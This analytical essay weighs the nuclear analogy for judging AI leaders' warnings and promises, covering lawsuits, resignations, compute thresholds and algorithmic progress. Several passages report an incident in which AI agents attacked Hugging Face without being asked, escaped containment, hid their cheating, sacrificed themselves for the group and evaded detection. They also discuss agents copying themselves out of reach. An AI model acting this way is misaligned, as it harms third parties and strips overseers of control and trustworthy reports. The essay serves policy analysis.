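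The atomic forecasters' record also suggests which of these promises to trust. They predicted first achievements well, but costs and quantities badly. Altman's correct forecast about new insights concerned a first achievement. Curing most major diseases is more like supplying most of the world's electricity, since it depends on clinical trials, regulators, factories and prices as well as discoveries. Amodei began his career as a biologist and knows more about medicine than Strauss knew about reactors, but he has not published a list of the diseases he means.

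## Where the atomic precedent fails for AI leaders

The atomic record helps people judge AI leaders only as far as the two cases are alike, and scholars disagree about how alike they are. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the literature, finds that nuclear models seem to dominate proposals for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. It also reports a common objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. This objection is weaker when AI is compared with atomic energy as a whole, which included power stations and medical radioisotopes.

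*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the analogy for military AI, partly because AI researchers already know the basic ideas of nuclear deterrence. Their familiarity with these ideas makes the analogy convenient, but it doesn't show that the ideas apply to military AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) distrusts the comfort these analogies offer. He writes that people who compare AI with the nuclear arms race know that the world survived it, so the comparison implies that AI will turn out well too.

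Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan with AI in mind, drew mostly political lessons from it. Radical plans for international control can win broad support, but that support may be shallow or cynical. Secrecy may do harm, technical experts need political skill, and governments are more likely to muddle through than to follow a grand strategy. These lessons are about how governments behave, so they could hold for AI even though computer chips and uranium are very different. The comparison between the physicists and the AI leaders themselves is less reliable.

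### Government advisers and company heads

The atomic physicists worked for a government that owned what they made. The 1946 Act barred private companies from owning fissile material. Oppenheimer and DuBridge could advise the AEC, but they could not decide what it built, and they held no shares in the result. Apart from the Franck Report and a few private letters, their warnings came after the bomb existed.

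AI leaders warn about their technology while they are still building and selling it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. In 财新网's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), Tooze considers AI's commercial origin the truly new part of the danger and traces it to the mixture of technology and business behind search engines and advertising.

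On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked people who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he admits that he once played down his colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing work he loved. He accepts that employees have good reasons to stay, such as access to information that the public lacks. But he thinks that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, and that shareholders and profits limit what chief executives will do. He is also recruiting researchers for his own nonprofit, LawZero.

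Some insiders agree with much of this. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that when another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September, important staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

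Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence. But the project's best-known resignation did not stop the bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and the laboratory tested one about seven months later. Bengio's plan depends on many people leaving together and having somewhere else to work.

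On 12 November four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that AI might wipe people out. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their argument that companies in other industries cannot excuse dangerous products by calling them inevitable. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and call five practices unlawful, including building AI that improves itself. A day later, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

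Linus Pauling, Bertrand Russell and others tried something similar in 1958, when they asked an American court to stop nuclear tests. Judges dismissed the case because the tests threatened the plaintiffs no more than anyone else, and because such decisions belonged to the President and Congress. A private company cannot so easily claim that its products are national policy. But California requires private plaintiffs who sue under this law to have lost money or property, which may be hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened.

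The lawsuit also gives people some reason to take the warnings more seriously. If plaintiffs can quote a warning in court, giving it carries legal risk, so it is harder to dismiss as advertising.

Amodei's best reply to the charge of profiting from danger is his "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He has not measured which effect is larger, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's existence makes AI safer. But a chief executive can act on a warning. Amodei can postpone a training run, and has done so, whereas Franck's committee could only write to the Secretary of War.

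### A tested bomb and a disputed catastrophe

After August 1945, nobody could reasonably doubt that one atomic bomb could wreck a city. The larger claim, that atomic war would end civilisation, is still a forecast.

AI leaders have no Hiroshima to point to. Their best evidence is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that uncontrolled agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, though Benton says that hundreds of agents took part.

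The incident shows that AI agents can carry out serious attacks nobody asked for, but much more capable agents may not do the same, because developers may correct the fault first. In forecasting catastrophe, Amodei assumes that agents will become more capable while staying about as badly behaved. People who reject his forecast can accept everything he says about July and dispute only that assumption.

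The AI leaders can reply that the Franck Report also came before any proof. It was finished five weeks before the first atomic test, and it was right about the bomb's power. But the physicists had much better grounds for their prediction. A nuclear reactor had been running since 1942, and they could measure how many neutrons each fission released. Even so, when scientists at Los Alamos bet on the power of the first test, Oppenheimer guessed 300 tons of TNT and Teller guessed 45,000, which is 150 times as much. Nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI system could take over a computer network, let alone a country.

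Researchers disagree about how fast AI is advancing. Pretraining loss, one measure of progress, shows how badly a model predicts text before its later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But tests of the models' abilities showed no equivalent acceleration, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

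The leaders can also say that waiting for proof may be fatal. The world could respond to Hiroshima, but people might have no chance to respond if AI took control permanently. This is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence, but some evidence is still needed, because someone can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any technology. Reports of smaller failures therefore matter a great deal. In October Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter asking for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

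### When the benefits arrive

The atomic bomb came twelve years before Shippingport supplied its first electricity, and nuclear power provided only about 2 per cent of the world's electricity in 1970. Apart from radioisotopes, the benefits that DuBridge was willing to give up were still hypothetical.

With AI, the benefits have come before the catastrophe its leaders warn about. People already pay enough for AI models to make Anthropic profitable. A government that banned today's models would deprive people of something they use, whereas rationing uranium in 1945 would not have cut off any household's electricity. AI leaders' promises also deserve more trust than the physicists' did in one respect, because people can try the product.

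This doesn't mean that anyone needs the next model. A government could let companies keep selling the AI they have but stop them from training anything more capable. Users would then lose only future benefits, as the public would have if atomic development had stopped in 1945.

Amodei answers that the cures he expects from AI are urgent. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in roughly 30 million more deaths. But more than 8 billion people are alive, so the delay would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Anyone who believes both Amodei's promise and his warning should therefore accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk by even that much.

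Amodei does want to slow down now, though he thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Franck's committee had no similar use for delay, because more time would have given the United States a larger stockpile but would not have made an atomic bomb less destructive.

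### One model for both uses

A power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because its fuel is too dilute. Anyone who wants to make a bomb from that fuel must first extract the plutonium in a separate plant, and inspectors can watch for that.

With AI, the same model may do both useful work and damage. Amodei says that AI can bring about "great good *and* great ill", much like the human mind. A model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also be able to help someone make a virus more dangerous, and the user only has to change the request. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and try to block them with filters. But the model still has the ability, and a thief who copied it might remove these safeguards.

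A list of permitted plants therefore cannot separate safe AI from dangerous AI in the way the Acheson–Lilienthal plan was meant to separate safe atomic work from dangerous work. Regulators would have to judge a whole model or monitor how people use it. AI leaders can no longer promise the benefits simply by asking the world to ban the dangerous version.

The difference is smaller than it looks, though. India's bomb came from a research reactor, so peaceful and military atomic technology were not fully separate either. Some AI is also fairly easy to separate from the danger. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has been useful to biologists and cannot plan a cyberattack. Bengio hopes to go further with LawZero, which is trying to build AI that will not scheme against people. Canada and Germany have committed more than 200 million dollars to the work,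 but nobody knows yet whether such a system could do everything customers want from ordinary agents.

### A technology that can act

A bomb can go off by accident, but it can't try to escape human control, as an AI system might. All the dangers that the atomic scientists described depended on what people would do, so they looked for a solution in politics.

AI agents choose their own steps towards a goal, and can choose steps that their makers would forbid. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Amodei, some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. This loss of control has no atomic counterpart. The closest is the danger that Alvin Weinberg saw in peaceful reactors, which also needed constant care, although a reactor that overheats does not hide this from its operators.

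Even if every government kept an agreement on AI, engineers would still have to solve the technical problem of making it safe. Deterrence might not help either. The Soviet Union had cities to lose, but an AI system that could copy itself to other computers might have nothing that anyone could threaten.

The incident probably happened because agents do what their training rewards, so a sceptic can call "loss of control" a dramatic name for faulty software. But engineers normally find faults by watching a program fail, and these agents tried to avoid detection.

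AI's ability to act on its own may also make an agreement easier to reach. In 1946 an American bomb threatened the Soviet Union but not the United States, so each government wanted the bomb for itself and feared it only in the other's hands. An AI system that nobody controls would also threaten the country that built it. Bengio wrote that the Security Council had met to discuss a danger "that no country built and none can contain alone". The United States and China still have to believe that they share this danger, and each may hope to keep control of its own systems while gaining an advantage over the other.

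### Uranium and computing power

Every atomic bomb needs uranium or material made using it, and physics sets a minimum amount. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Eighty years later, a modern design still needs roughly four. A body that controlled uranium could therefore have limited the number of bombs for decades.

The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. Lawmakers measure it by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform that many in a little over three months.

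On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that make this threshold look less secure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in AI's capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of those that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research.

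Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the requirement falls about sixfold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times, and cites an older estimate of three times for the years up to 2023. If the requirement falls by a factor of *f* each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train will take 10²⁵ after log 10 / log *f* years.

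| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The higher figures are doubtful. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the 60× estimate objected that they depend on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used a lot of computing power inefficiently. But even at the slowest rate, any fixed threshold soon misses models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

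Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the higher threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which counts in the proposal's favour. But at Epoch AI's rate, the change would gain about 15 months.

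*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls Kaplan's figures really bad news for treaties that rely on verifying computing power. Inspectors could probably find a data centre with 30,000 chips, but one with a few hundred would be much easier to hide. A forum member replied that Anthropic's strongest models had probably needed more than 10²⁶ operations, so the most dangerous abilities may still require large data centres.

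Computing power is also easier to control than uranium in some ways. Prospectors found uranium in many countries, but only a few factories can make the most advanced chips. Many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, so a secret project with few chips might gain less than the yearly averages suggest. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit all the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, including for research. Unlike a limit on single training runs, this would slow the companies that discover better algorithms.

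OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies limit pretraining loss instead. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve problems. In an example Radar Digital gives from Kaplan's data, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. If companies limited only loss, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could create new dangers. Anthropic would rather test what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI they do.

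Limiting access to computing power can slow AI development, but it cannot be the lasting barrier that control of uranium might have been. And once someone has trained a model, anyone who steals the file can run copies without training it again.

### What weakens the leaders' case and what strengthens it

AI leaders argue that AI is dangerous enough to need limits and valuable enough to keep building, and that companies like theirs should build it.

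| Difference | Weakens | Strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The claim that their companies should set the pace | Their power to act on their own warnings |
| Proof | The warning | |
| Timing | | The promise, because people already use AI |
| Separability | The hope of keeping the benefits without the danger | |
| Agency | The claim that building can safely continue | The warning, and the case for rivals to cooperate |
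| Control point | The hope that governments can enforce limits for long | The case for acting soon |

Overall, the differences support the case for limits more than the case for building. The main exception is the lack of proof, which matters less after each incident like the one in July. The commercial position of AI leaders mainly weakens their claim that they should decide how fast to go, but it is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

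*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks. Domestic governance is also more practical now than it was in 1946, when the makers of the bomb worked for the government, because a government can restrain private AI companies by passing a law.
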